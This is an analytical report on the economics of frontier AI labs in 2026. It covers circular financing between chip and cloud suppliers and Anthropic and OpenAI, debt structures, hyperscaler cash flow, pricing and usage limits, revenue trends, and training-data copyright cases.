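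Broadcom's agreement is the strangest. Anthropic can pay rent on its equipment with notes, which are promises to pay later, up to a total of $42 billion. It can never draw the money in cash or use it for anything else. The final prospectus puts the rent at about $125.2 billion over five years, so the notes could cover a third of it. (A September draft had put the leases at $161.2 billion.)

The notes carry 9% interest a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a breach period. Each quarter's interest is added to the debt, so a dollar of rent deferred for five years at 9% grows to

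$1 × (1 + 0.09 ÷ 4)^20 = $1.56.

At 13% it grows to $1.90. Those rates are high for a company with more than $100 billion in the bank, which has no obvious reason to use the notes while its cash lasts. The notes look like insurance for a bad year, when Broadcom would rather accept an IOU than have Anthropic stop renting the racks.

### Following a dollar from Amazon to Anthropic and back

Suppose Amazon buys a dollar's worth of new Anthropic shares, and Anthropic spends the dollar on Amazon's cloud. In the third quarter of 2026, the cloud business made $17.8 billion of operating profit on revenue of $46 billion, or 39 cents per dollar of sales. If Anthropic's contract is about as profitable as the average, Amazon spends about 61 cents to provide the computing.

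Amazon now has its dollar back and has, in effect, exchanged computing that cost it 61 cents for shares priced at a dollar. Its accounts show a dollar of revenue and 39 cents of profit that would not exist without its own investment. If Anthropic later fails, Amazon writes off the shares and loses 61 cents overall.

Whether this circular spending can continue depends on how much Anthropic earns from the compute it buys. In the third quarter it earned $1.72 from customers for each dollar it spent on compute, enough to buy the same amount again and pay some salaries. A lab that earned only 50 cents per dollar would need at least another 50 cents from investors to buy the same amount again. If those investors were also its suppliers, they could keep selling it that much compute only as long as they kept investing.

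Cash is harder to trace. Anthropic can spend money from Google on Amazon's chips or on staff, and nobody can tell which investor's cash paid a particular bill. With Broadcom's notes, no money changes hands until the debt falls due.

### Microsoft and OpenAI since 2019

Microsoft and OpenAI made a similar arrangement years earlier. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion, and OpenAI agreed to use Microsoft's Azure as its only cloud. Microsoft added more in 2021 and announced a multibillion-dollar investment in January 2023, which press reports put at $10 billion. In return it received a license to OpenAI's technology, exclusive rights to host the models and a share of OpenAI's revenue, reportedly 20%. Microsoft thus funded OpenAI's computing and earned money from supplying it, from selling the resulting models and from OpenAI's own sales.

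Exclusivity became a problem once OpenAI wanted more compute than Microsoft was willing to build. In January 2025 Microsoft accepted a right of first refusal on new capacity in place of exclusivity, which let OpenAI go to Oracle and others if Microsoft declined. Microsoft gave up that right when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. After the restructuring, Microsoft held about 27% of the new company, then worth roughly $135 billion, and OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft also kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032.

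The October agreement tied other terms to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI had to use Azure to give programmers access to its models until an expert panel confirmed that it had reached AGI. The revenue share would also last until then, so both companies had billions of dollars at stake in how AGI was defined.

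Microsoft and OpenAI removed most of this in April 2026. OpenAI can now sell its products through any cloud, though Azure remains its primary cloud and normally gets new products first. Microsoft's license is no longer exclusive. OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft the revenue share through 2030 at the same rate, regardless of OpenAI's technical progress, up to a fixed total. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of what it earns from selling the models.

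If the 20% revenue share applied to all $10 billion of OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, it would have cost OpenAI about $2 billion. Microsoft gave up control over where OpenAI buys and sells in return for a large order and a predictable income. Microsoft probably had little choice, since a lab that needs several times more computing each year will outgrow almost any single supplier.

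### Nvidia's and AMD's deals with OpenAI

Nvidia's September 2025 letter of intent with OpenAI tied investment directly to chip purchases. Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in stages, as OpenAI installed each of 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, and the money from each stage could help pay for the next installation. In early 2026, Nvidia replaced that plan by taking a $30 billion stake in OpenAI.

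OpenAI announced in February that Amazon would invest up to $50 billion in the same fundraising round, starting with $15 billion and adding the rest if certain conditions were met. So two companies that sell OpenAI chips or computing promised up to $80 billion of the round's eventual $122 billion.

AMD's deal with OpenAI in October 2025 works in the opposite direction, because the supplier offers its own shares to the customer. OpenAI agreed to install 6 gigawatts of AMD chips, and AMD gave it warrants, which are rights to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for one cent each. OpenAI can use the warrants in stages, as it installs chips and AMD's share price reaches certain targets, the highest of which is $600.

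At $600 a share, the full set of shares would be worth $96 billion, or $16 billion per gigawatt. Servers and networking cost roughly $24 billion per gigawatt by Epoch AI's figures, so OpenAI could recover about two-thirds of that cost by selling the shares. This would dilute AMD's other shareholders, though they would probably accept that at such a high share price. If the share price stays low, OpenAI won't receive part of this discount.

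### Borrowing against chips and rent

A lab can also benefit from a supplier's credit rating without receiving any of the supplier's money. Epoch AI traced how this worked for the $34.5 billion of debt financing Anthropic's TPU systems. Funds run by the investment firm Apollo led the lending, with Blackstone and several banks. They lent to a company, created only for this deal, that buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent covers the interest and repays the loan, and the lenders can claim the racks if the rent stops.

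Lenders divided the debt into layers that absorb losses in a fixed order.

| Layer | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (senior) | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
| A2 (senior) | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B (junior) | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

If Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom could take over the lease or have the racks sold. It would then cover what the A1 and A2 lenders were still owed, up to a reported $29 billion. The B lenders would get whatever remained after that.

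Broadcom's promise is worth at most 2.75 percentage points a year to lenders, the gap between A2 and B. On $24 billion, that is $660 million a year. The true figure is lower because part of the gap reflects A2 lenders being repaid before B lenders.

Google's role in financing the buildings is similar to Broadcom's. Anthropic rents its data centers from Fluidstack, which rents them from the developers. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google protects the developers' lenders against part of the loss. For its support at Lake Mariner, one of the five sites, Google received rights to acquire shares in the developer, TeraWulf. Lenders there still charge 7.75% interest, which Epoch AI attributes to possible construction delays and the limits on Google's support.

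Cloud companies borrow in a similar way. On The Information's panel of cloud executives, CoreWeave's Nick Robbins said that lenders will always finance construction backed by "investment-grade" contracts, meaning contracts with customers that rating agencies consider unlikely to default. Marc Boroditsky of Nebius said his company could borrow on Meta's credit because Meta had promised to buy any GPU capacity that Nebius failed to sell. The executives spoke at a sponsored event and had an interest in sounding creditworthy, but the Anthropic loans are consistent with what they described.

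### The dispute over circular financing

Critics call these deals circular because a supplier's money can return to it as revenue. In November, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described AI's financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It warned that the resulting connections make stress in one area increasingly likely to spread to others.

Critics argue that suppliers' investments in labs can inflate demand. In their account, a supplier invests in a lab, the lab orders more than its customers' payments would justify, and the supplier reports higher sales. The supplier's share price then rises, which makes its next investment easier, and other companies build factories and data centers to meet the orders. In the late 1990s, makers of telecom equipment lent heavily to new network companies, and when the borrowers failed, the manufacturers lost both the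 loans and the future orders.

One defense of circular financing is that suppliers in many industries lend to their customers. Aircraft and car makers do so routinely, and they are well placed to lend because they know what their products are worth secondhand. Epoch AI describes the Anthropic loans similarly, as suppliers using their credit to help finance deployments that benefit them. On this view, the arrangement does no harm if the customer has a real business.

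Both sides can cite the same contracts. The financing is a healthy loan, rather than a source of inflated demand, if customers outside these deals ultimately pay for the computing, and Anthropic has good evidence that they do. In the first nine months of 2026, it had $33.3 billion in revenue and $18.9 billion in compute costs. Its operations generated cash, so it could have paid its current bills without any supplier's investment.

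EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reports that about 44% of that revenue came through the marketplaces of Anthropic's cloud suppliers, down from 48% a year earlier. In most of these sales, an outside business buys Claude and the cloud company only handles the billing. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft also buy Anthropic's models for themselves, and the 44% figure doesn't show how much they buy. Some of Anthropic's other customers are start-ups spending their investors' money, so part of the demand could disappear if venture funding dried up.

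The charge fits OpenAI better, because investors still pay for about half of its spending and suppliers had promised up to two-thirds of its largest funding round. Demand for its products is still real, since hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT and revenue is growing quickly. But OpenAI couldn't buy as much computing as it does without outside capital, and its suppliers would sell less if that capital ran out.

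Apollo and Blackstone lent $4.5 billion of the TPU debt, or 13% of the total, without a supplier's guarantee, at 8.5% interest. They have no chips to sell, so this part of the debt can't be just a way for a supplier to sell its own chips. It shows that outsiders will take some of Anthropic's risk at a price, but it is weak evidence of whether they would have lent the other $30 billion on those terms.

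Losses at one company could spread to others even if demand is real. Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic, has agreed to lend it the money for the lease payments, guarantees much of Anthropic's TPU debt and owns shares in the company. A single bad year at Anthropic would put all four of these commitments at risk. Broadcom seems well aware of this, since it wrote in a filing that use of the capacity is "dependent on Anthropic's continued commercial success", as quoted in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*.

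Amazon has more money at stake. It valued its Anthropic holdings at $238.7 billion at the end of September, more than twice what Anthropic has committed to spend on Amazon's cloud, according to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). If Anthropic's value collapsed, Amazon would lose much of that sum and a large customer at the same time. Smaller suppliers depend more heavily on Anthropic. Anthropic's yearly commitments to SpaceX equal 63% of SpaceX's revenue, and its yearly commitments to Nscale are about 23 times Nscale's revenue.

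Outsiders also have trouble seeing these connections, which supports the Bank's word "opaque". Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' 2026 filings and found 18 relationships, only four of which both sides named. Alphabet calls Anthropic "a private company" when it discloses its commitment. The omissions may be legal, since a contract can be huge for Anthropic but minor for Alphabet, but an investor who reads only one company's filings will miss most of the network.

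The Bank of England's estimates give a sense of how far a shock could spread. The Bank expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, around 8% of all investment-grade corporate bonds, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). It also puts their total potential exposure at just over $4 trillion. This figure adds existing debt to leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, so it isn't a forecast of losses.

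### Whether capital will limit the growth of compute

Epoch AI argued in August 2026 that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. It pointed to the nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's buildout, much of which lenders agreed to before the company's sales rose sharply. Anthropic needed only a believable promise to pay rent and a supplier willing to back that promise, rather than the cash to buy the equipment. Since then, both Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue have grown, which should make the next loans easier to get.

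The case study covers only one borrower, the fastest-growing one, and leaves out deals that fell through. The argument also depends on suppliers having stronger finances than the labs, but the suppliers' finances have weakened. These suppliers include the parent companies that fund Google DeepMind's and Meta's labs from their own cash flow.

The hyperscalers' capital expenditure has grown by about 70% a year since 2023, and their operating cash flow by about 23%. Epoch AI projected from these trends that capital expenditure would exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Advisor Perspectives (2026) estimates that this had already happened in the second quarter. If both kept growing at these rates, capital expenditure would be about 38% larger than operating cash flow a year after overtaking it (1.70 ÷ 1.23 ≈ 1.38).

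The third-quarter results were close to the forecast. Free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital expenditure) was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, according to 张.

| Company | Free cash flow, Q3 2026 | Expected capital expenditure, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −$33.5 billion | About $220 billion |
| Alphabet | −$9.1 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | −$2.1 billion | $135–145 billion |
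| Microsoft | +$18.6 billion | $170 billion |

Together they spent about $26 billion more than they took in. But a single quarter's figures can be misleading. Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European fine and was stocking up on TPUs to sell. Microsoft looked better partly because some suppliers delivered data center capacity late, which pushed spending into later quarters. Even so, *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the four companies' capital expenditure at more than $210 billion, up 84% from a year earlier.

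Amazon's decline in free cash flow looks less like a one-off. The figure was about $26 billion in the year to March 2025 and $1.2 billion in the following year, according to The Next Web (2026). In the year to September 2026 it was −$42.4 billion.

Shareholders have started to object to the spending, which matters for labs funded by a parent company. Meta's shares fell after it reported earnings that "looked pretty strong at first glance" (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). Meta sells little computing to outsiders, so most of its return has to come from better advertising. Alphabet's shares dropped by more than 12% in a day even though its cloud revenue had doubled in a year. Neither parent has cut its lab's budget as a result, as far as outsiders can tell, but each lab now has to share its parent's spare cash with bondholders.

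All of these companies have plenty of ways to raise money. Alphabet had already sold $85 billion of new shares, and Amazon had issued bonds, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. 张 argues that negative cash flow is dangerous only if orders turn out not to be real, revenue doesn't arrive or financing stops. The rating agency S&P expects the group's free cash flow to stay negative in 2026 and 2027 and to recover by about 2029. Epoch AI can therefore be right both that the largest companies can no longer fund construction from their own cash and that lenders are still willing to make up the difference.

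Capital may become more expensive, though, and the Bank of England thinks AI's demand for it may already be helping to push up interest rates worldwide. Guarantees also have a limit. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to extend their arrangement to more than 20 gigawatts by 2028, for OpenAI as well as Anthropic. If Broadcom promised $29 billion for each gigawatt, as it did for roughly the first one, its guarantees would total $580 billion, about nine times its revenue in the 2025 financial year. The most it guaranteed at any one time would be lower, because each guarantee shrinks as the lab pays its rent. Even so, a buildout of that size would need more guarantors, or far more lenders willing to depend on the labs themselves, as the holders of the $4.5 billion did in return for 8.5%.

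## How labs earn money from their models

A lender without a supplier's guarantee has to rely on what the lab's customers will pay. Some customers pay a flat monthly fee, and others pay for what they use. Every request raises the lab's costs, but requests from customers on a flat fee bring in no extra income.

### What customers pay for

Labs measure use in tokens, the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model processes. Developers who build Claude into their own software pay more for output tokens, which the model produces, than for input tokens, which they send to it. Sacra lists Anthropic's prices as of late 2026. The last column shows what an imaginary coding job with 2 million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens would cost at those prices.

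| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Price of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 | $5 |
| Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $10 |
| Fable 5.1 | $10 | $50 | $25 |

When customers pay by usage, revenue rises along with inference costs, so heavy users are good customers. The heaviest use comes from agents, models that carry out long tasks step by step with little supervision. An agent fixing a bug sends many requests, often including the same files, and the customer pays for each request, with a discount for repeated input. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic earned $26.3 billion from usage charges, or 79% of its revenue, and the other $6.9 billion from subscriptions.

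Enterprise contracts combine a fee per employee with charges for tokens. Anthropic's self-service plan for companies starts at $20 a month for each employee, with a minimum of 20 employees, and charges for tokens on top. A company that signs up 1,000 people pays $20,000 a month before anyone uses the model. Kahn reports that Anthropic also offers cheaper tokens to companies that commit to a minimum spend over several years and can't cancel. These deals are Anthropic's closest equivalent to the take-or-pay contracts it signs with its suppliers.

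About 44% of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces, where Amazon, Google or Microsoft keeps a cut of each sale. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, a lab that reports gross revenue records $100 of revenue and $20 of expenses, while a lab that reports net revenue records $80 of revenue. Gross reporting makes a lab look bigger, although the profit is the same.

Anthropic reports gross revenue, and Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* argues that this inflates its headline figures compared with those of companies that report net revenue. The effect is too small to change which lab is ahead. Even if cloud companies kept half of every sale they handled, which is unlikely, Anthropic's third-quarter net revenue would have been about $13 billion.

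### Why a flat subscription needs a usage limit

Claude Pro costs $20 a month, and the two Max plans cost $100 and $200. Suppose a programmer on the $200 plan runs Claude Code on Opus 5.5 for 20 days a month, using 25 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens a day. Billed by the token, at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, the same usage would cost $140 a day, or $2,800 a month.

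Anthropic's own cost is much lower. It spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026, according to Kahn, or about 15 cents for each dollar of revenue. If a dollar's worth of tokens at list price also costs Anthropic 15 cents, its monthly result on one subscriber is

fee − 0.15 × list price of the tokens used.

Anthropic loses $220 on the programmer, who pays $200 and costs $420 to serve. It breaks even when a subscriber uses about $1,333 worth of tokens. A light user who uses $200 worth costs $30 to serve, which leaves a profit of $170, so Anthropic earns a combined profit of $290 from three light users and the programmer.

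If the programmer lets agents run overnight and uses three times as much, the loss on that account grows to $1,060, and the four accounts together lose $550. Nobody could type enough questions to use that much, but agents can run unattended. Raising the fee wouldn't help much, because light users would move to a cheaper plan and leave the heavy users behind. A usage limit is more effective because it caps the loss from any one account. The lab can set the limit above the break-even point if most subscribers never reach it.

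The 15 cents is a company-wide average, and the example ignores the discount for repeated input, so the real break-even point could be quite different. When compute is scarce, as it was for Anthropic in 2026, serving a profitable subscriber can mean turning away a customer who would pay $2,800 for the same tokens. The lab then has a reason to tighten its limits even though its costs haven't changed.

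Usage limits are awkward to advertise. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says*, Anthropic promoted Max as offering "5x or 20x more usage", and in November 2026 a US judge allowed key claims over that wording to proceed while dismissing others. The court has not decided whether the advertising misled anyone. If the 20x figure belongs to the $200 plan, its subscribers get twenty times the usage of Pro for ten times the price. The heaviest users would then get the best deal, which would make the limit more important.

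An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* expects subscriptions to disappear as people hand more work to agents. That seems premature, since subscriptions brought in $6.9 billion in nine months and are how many customers first use Claude. A lab could also keep the flat fee for conversations and charge by the token for automated work.

### OpenAI's free users and its move into advertising

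OpenAI earns much of its revenue from consumers. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by August 2026, most of them on the free version. Emarketer's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* forecast that 30% of US internet users would use ChatGPT weekly in 2026, compared with 21.8% for Google's Gemini and 5.4% for Claude.

Free users pay nothing, so each request they make adds to a lab's loss. They accounted for 40% to 50% of OpenAI's inference spending in 2025, or about $4 billion, according to an estimate by Sevilla and colleagues. That is a little over $4 for each of the roughly 900 million weekly users OpenAI had at the end of that year. The cost per person is small, but OpenAI can recover it for people who never subscribe only if somebody else pays.

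Advertisers could cover the cost of serving free users. OpenAI has begun testing ads in the free version of ChatGPT and in Go, a low-priced subscription. Epoch AI estimated that ads could bring in $2 billion to $15 billion a year, which would have covered between half and nearly four times the cost of serving free users in 2025. The number of free users has grown since then.

Advertising income depends on what users see and buy, while the cost of serving them depends on how much compute their requests need. A short conversation about which tent to buy might easily earn enough from ads to cover its cost. An agent that spends an hour on a spreadsheet uses far more compute and offers few chances to show an ad. A lab that relies on ads therefore has good reason to give free users small, cheap models and reserve agents for paying users.

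Anthropic ran a Super Bowl campaign promising that Claude would stay free of ads. It gives up little ad revenue for now because its consumer audience is much smaller. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* told advertisers that the company was building software for them to use, rather than an ad network.

### Current revenue and the slowdown in late 2026

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
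| Revenue, Q3 2026 | About $10 billion (press reports) | $17.0 billion (filing) |
| Growth from the previous quarter | Nearly 50% | 47% |
| Growth from a year earlier | Nearly threefold | About twelvefold |
| Latest annualized revenue | About $50 billion (end of November) | About $80 billion (end of October, Sacra's estimate) |
| Advertising | Tests in the free and Go plans | Pledge to stay ad-free |

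The quarterly figures are recognized revenue, which a company may count only once it has delivered the service. When sales are growing, annualized revenue is much higher than recognized revenue. Anthropic recognized $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Prokerala's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). Its annualized revenue at the end of 2025 was $9 billion.

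Annualized revenue reveals a stall in sales sooner than quarterly revenue does. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of both September and November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). If it stays there through December, OpenAI will recognize about $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter, 25% more than in the third, even though sales were flat during the quarter. OpenAI's quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its managers' projections.

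Anthropic's slowdown began earlier. Its quarterly revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Growth in its annualized revenue slowed more sharply, from about 39% a month between the end of 2025 and late May ($9 billion to $47 billion) to about 7% a month between July and October ($65 billion to $80 billion). The July and October figures are outside estimates, and Anthropic left its October figure blank in the first amendment to its S-1. At an annualized $80 billion, Anthropic would take in $20 billion in the fourth quarter, 18% more than in the third.

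Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to Anthropic's models losing ground to OpenAI's, and also mentions problems with data retention on Fable and a possible summer lull. He expects growth to have picked up again in the fourth quarter. Spending records are consistent with his main explanation. *OpenAI narrows gap as Anthropic's Fable 5 loses enterprise momentum* (Chang, 2026) reports that Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment, analyzed more than 70,000 US companies and found OpenAI gaining on Anthropic in business spending. The data cover only Ramp's customers. Over the whole third quarter, Anthropic still added more revenue than OpenAI, $5.4 billion against $3.3 billion.

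Anthropic told investors that "we cannot assure you that it will continue to grow at all". Such warnings are routine in a prospectus, but this one is worth taking seriously because Anthropic made its compute commitments expecting much more growth.

### How easily customers could leave

Nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, or about $1.1 billion, came from two customers. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that Reuters found this in a draft of the prospectus but didn't name the customers. Anthropic has since become less dependent on any one buyer. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer accounted for more than 10% of revenue, and the five largest together accounted for about 25%. By the third quarter, the top five's share had fallen to 21%.

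But the company is now much larger, and those five customers' 21% came to about $3.6 billion in the third quarter, more than Anthropic's adjusted operating profit of roughly $2.5 billion. Beyond them, the business is fairly broad. About 11,900 customers had each paid at least $100,000 over the previous year, and around 250 of them had paid more than $10 million, according to Rijo. The 11,900 supplied 74% of revenue, and some 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest, paying an average of about $230 each, close to the price of a year of Claude Pro.

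Many of Anthropic's largest customers have no long-term contract, and the Morningstar analyst called the revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual". At the end of September, customers had contracted to pay Anthropic $13.8 billion for services it had yet to deliver, up from $10.8 billion in June. The $13.8 billion equals less than two and a half months of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic owes its suppliers about $70 billion over the following year.

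Multi-year minimums would narrow this gap, but customers have little reason to accept them while prices are falling and the best model changes every few months. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* advised clients to resist long-term contracts. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reported that Anthropic has also been strict about discounts for customers who use up the tokens they bought, and that OpenAI's greater flexibility has given it a chance to win business. Refusing discounts makes sense for a lab that is short of compute, but customers may hold it against the lab when capacity is plentiful.

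Some of the labs' biggest customers are also their competitors. The Information's *Meta and Microsoft Work to Wean Staff Off Anthropic's Claude* reported in October that the two companies are trying to reduce their employees' use of Claude. Hale (2026), in *Meta and Microsoft want to stop their employees using Claude*, describes this as part of an effort by large technology companies to rely less on other firms' AI. Microsoft is also a supplier, reseller and shareholder of Anthropic. Google sells Claude on the same cloud platform as its own Gemini. The cloud companies earn money from selling Claude, so they are unlikely to drop it, but they have a reason to steer customers toward models whose revenue they don't have to share.

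Anthropic also creates conflicts by entering its customers' markets. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched Claude for Legal. Cursor, a coding tool that competes with Claude Code, built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese lab Moonshot. Start-ups that buy Claude to serve lawyers or programmers may lose clients to Anthropic products that use the same model.

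Anthropic may also have to turn some customers away. It estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms provided 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Strict enforcement would remove much of that revenue.

### Falling prices and cheaper models

Customers can spend less without leaving Anthropic. At the prices above, moving the imaginary coding job from Fable to Sonnet cuts the bill by 80%, if Sonnet can finish it with the same number of tokens. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Customers Switch to Cheaper Models Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported in August that customers were choosing cheaper alternatives to Anthropic's most powerful model. Many companies also use both OpenAI and Anthropic and shift work between them when a new model comes out.

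In June, Altman called companies' worries about cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). The consulting firm Bain had surveyed nearly 1,000 companies that invested in AI and concluded that "the value didn't arrive". Forrester found that some organizations had pulled back because of usage costs. But Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the same quarter, so any cuts by disappointed buyers were small compared with new spending.

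OpenAI has responded with large price cuts. In one week of August, its GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third by tokens processed on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, while Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. A cheap model can process more tokens than an expensive one and still earn less. But The Straits Times lists price cuts, along with better models and agents, among the reasons for OpenAI's recovery in the third quarter.

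Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, push prices down further. A commentary in Fortune (2026) estimates that they lower the price of inference by 30% to 50% a year. A lab whose prices fell at that rate would have to sell 43% to 100% more tokens each year to keep the same revenue.

Patience (2026) argues in *Patience on AI* that free models can affect prices without winning many customers. A buyer that could switch to a free model can negotiate harder with OpenAI or Anthropic, even if it never switches. In October Meta published Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model that can run on two Apple desktop computers. Meta earns nothing directly from the model, so it doesn't need to charge enough to cover the development cost.

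Anthropic's accounts suggest that the pressure has been milder so far. The $600 million it lost to price cuts and discounts between the second and third quarters was 3.4% of what third-quarter revenue would otherwise have been. Four such quarters would total about 13%, well below 30% to 50%. These figures leave out revenue lost when customers moved to cheaper models, so the full effect is larger. Anthropic also still charges five times as much for Fable as for Sonnet, which suggests that open-weight models hold down prices for routine work more than for the hardest tasks.

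### How the source of revenue affects research and products

A lab that charges by the token earns money for each hour an agent works, so one would expect Anthropic to concentrate on agents that can handle longer jobs. OpenAI has the same incentive with its business customers, but it also needs to keep its free users coming back and to answer them cheaply, because it loses money on work it gives away.

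The two companies' products partly fit this expectation. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025 and later added tools for lawyers and financial analysts, as well as Claude Security, which looks for weaknesses in software. OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making and sharing short AI videos. Sevilla and colleagues think Sora earned very little, and they estimate that it cost about $250 million to run in 2025, assuming users made 330 million ten-second videos. Spending that much on a free video app makes more sense if the aim is to build an audience.

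OpenAI has a large free audience, but it has also followed Anthropic into business software and is evidently pursuing customers who pay by use. It released its first coding agent two months after Claude Code and now also sells agents for office work. The Information credits OpenAI's third-quarter growth to its newer models and enterprise products.

The launches, price cuts, ad tests and Anthropic's pledge are all documented, but the claim that revenue determined what the labs' researchers worked on is an inference. The models' strengths could instead have determined where the revenue came from, since a lab whose models happen to be good at programming will find customers among programmers. Anthropic has another reason to work on coding. On Mowshowitz's reading of its S-1, the company plans to use AI to speed up the development of better AI and expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. A better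 coding agent would help with that even if it brought in no revenue.

Forrester predicts that pressure from public shareholders will lead Anthropic to make Claude Code cheaper to run before making it more capable. The prediction is plausible because lower running costs would raise the profit on every token, but customers can switch quickly if a competitor's agent does better work.

The claim that advertising will make ChatGPT more addictive is also an inference. If OpenAI earns more when people spend longer in the app, it has a reason to train its models to hold their attention. But a chatbot ad may be worth most when someone is about to buy something, and that conversation can be short. The incentive to hold attention will be stronger if OpenAI charges advertisers mainly for time and views than if it charges mainly for purchases.

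## Where training data comes from and what it costs

Customers supply a lab with data as well as money. Labs train on customers' conversations, text from the web, licensed archives, work commissioned from experts, and material generated by other models. Nearly all training data once came from the web. Since about 2024, labs have spent more and more on the other sources, though they still spend far more on compute.

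### Web text and the forecast that it would run out

Training starts with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Labs collect most of this text with crawlers, programs that download web pages automatically. The pages cost almost nothing, but labs pay to filter out spam and duplicates, and sometimes they later pay legal fees.

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (June 2024) estimated that the usable stock of public text written by people was around 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and for labs' ability to train on the same text more than once. They projected that language models would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued.

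A rough calculation shows why the date was so close. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, a twentieth of the 300 trillion in the stock. If datasets grew by a factor of two and a half each year, they would match the whole stock in a little over three years. Overtraining, which means training a small model on more text than its size calls for, would bring the date forward. Labs do it because small models are cheaper to run.

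Fortune (2024) reported that the forecast shortage could be a "bottleneck" for OpenAI. The first year of the forecast range is now nearly over, and progress hasn't stalled. One reason is that labs found they could also improve models in later stages of training. According to SemiAnalysis, all of OpenAI's gains came from these stages for 18 months, and it built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o. Anthropic, xAI and Google still made significant gains from larger pre-training runs over that period, so a shortage of text can't have been holding them back. SemiAnalysis attributes OpenAI's pause to problems with its own pre-training, which it has since fixed.

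Running out of new web text now looks less serious than it did in 2024, but the forecast runs to 2032 and could still prove correct. Labs no longer publish the size of their datasets, so outsiders can't tell how much of the stock is left.

### How copyright law affects the price of an archive

Publishers and forums own a lot of text that crawlers can't reach or that labs may not be allowed to copy, so some labs pay to license it. Reuters reported in 2024 that Google had agreed to pay Reddit about $60 million a year, and *The Wall Street Journal* valued OpenAI's deal with News Corp at up to $250 million over five years. But each archive is finite, and competitors can often license the same one.

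The price a lab pays for text depends largely on what would happen if it took the text without paying. American law allows copying without permission if it counts as fair use. Courts consider, among other things, how different the new use is from the original and whether it harms the market for the original.

In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled for AI companies on whether they could train models on copyrighted books. Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, as was scanning printed copies it had bought, but that downloading pirated books to build a permanent library was not. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the writers suing it had shown too little evidence of harm to their market, but he added that copying books for training without permission will often be illegal.

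Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 for each of about 480,000 books, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). At an illustrative $20 each, Anthropic could have bought one copy of every book for about $10 million, plus the cost of scanning, so the settlement was around 150 times the purchase price.

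Anthropic could have owed far more if it hadn't settled. US law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work when the infringement is willful, so a jury could have awarded anything from $360 million to $72 billion. The top of that range was sixteen times Anthropic's revenue in 2025. The settlement covered the piracy rather than the training, so labs can't use it to estimate what permission to train on a book is worth.

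In September 2026, however, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that ROSS Intelligence had no fair-use defense for training a legal search tool on case summaries from Westlaw, a competing service. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so labs can still argue that their own training is fair use. But the ruling should worry any lab whose model competes directly with the sources it was trained on, as a model that summarizes the news competes with newspapers.

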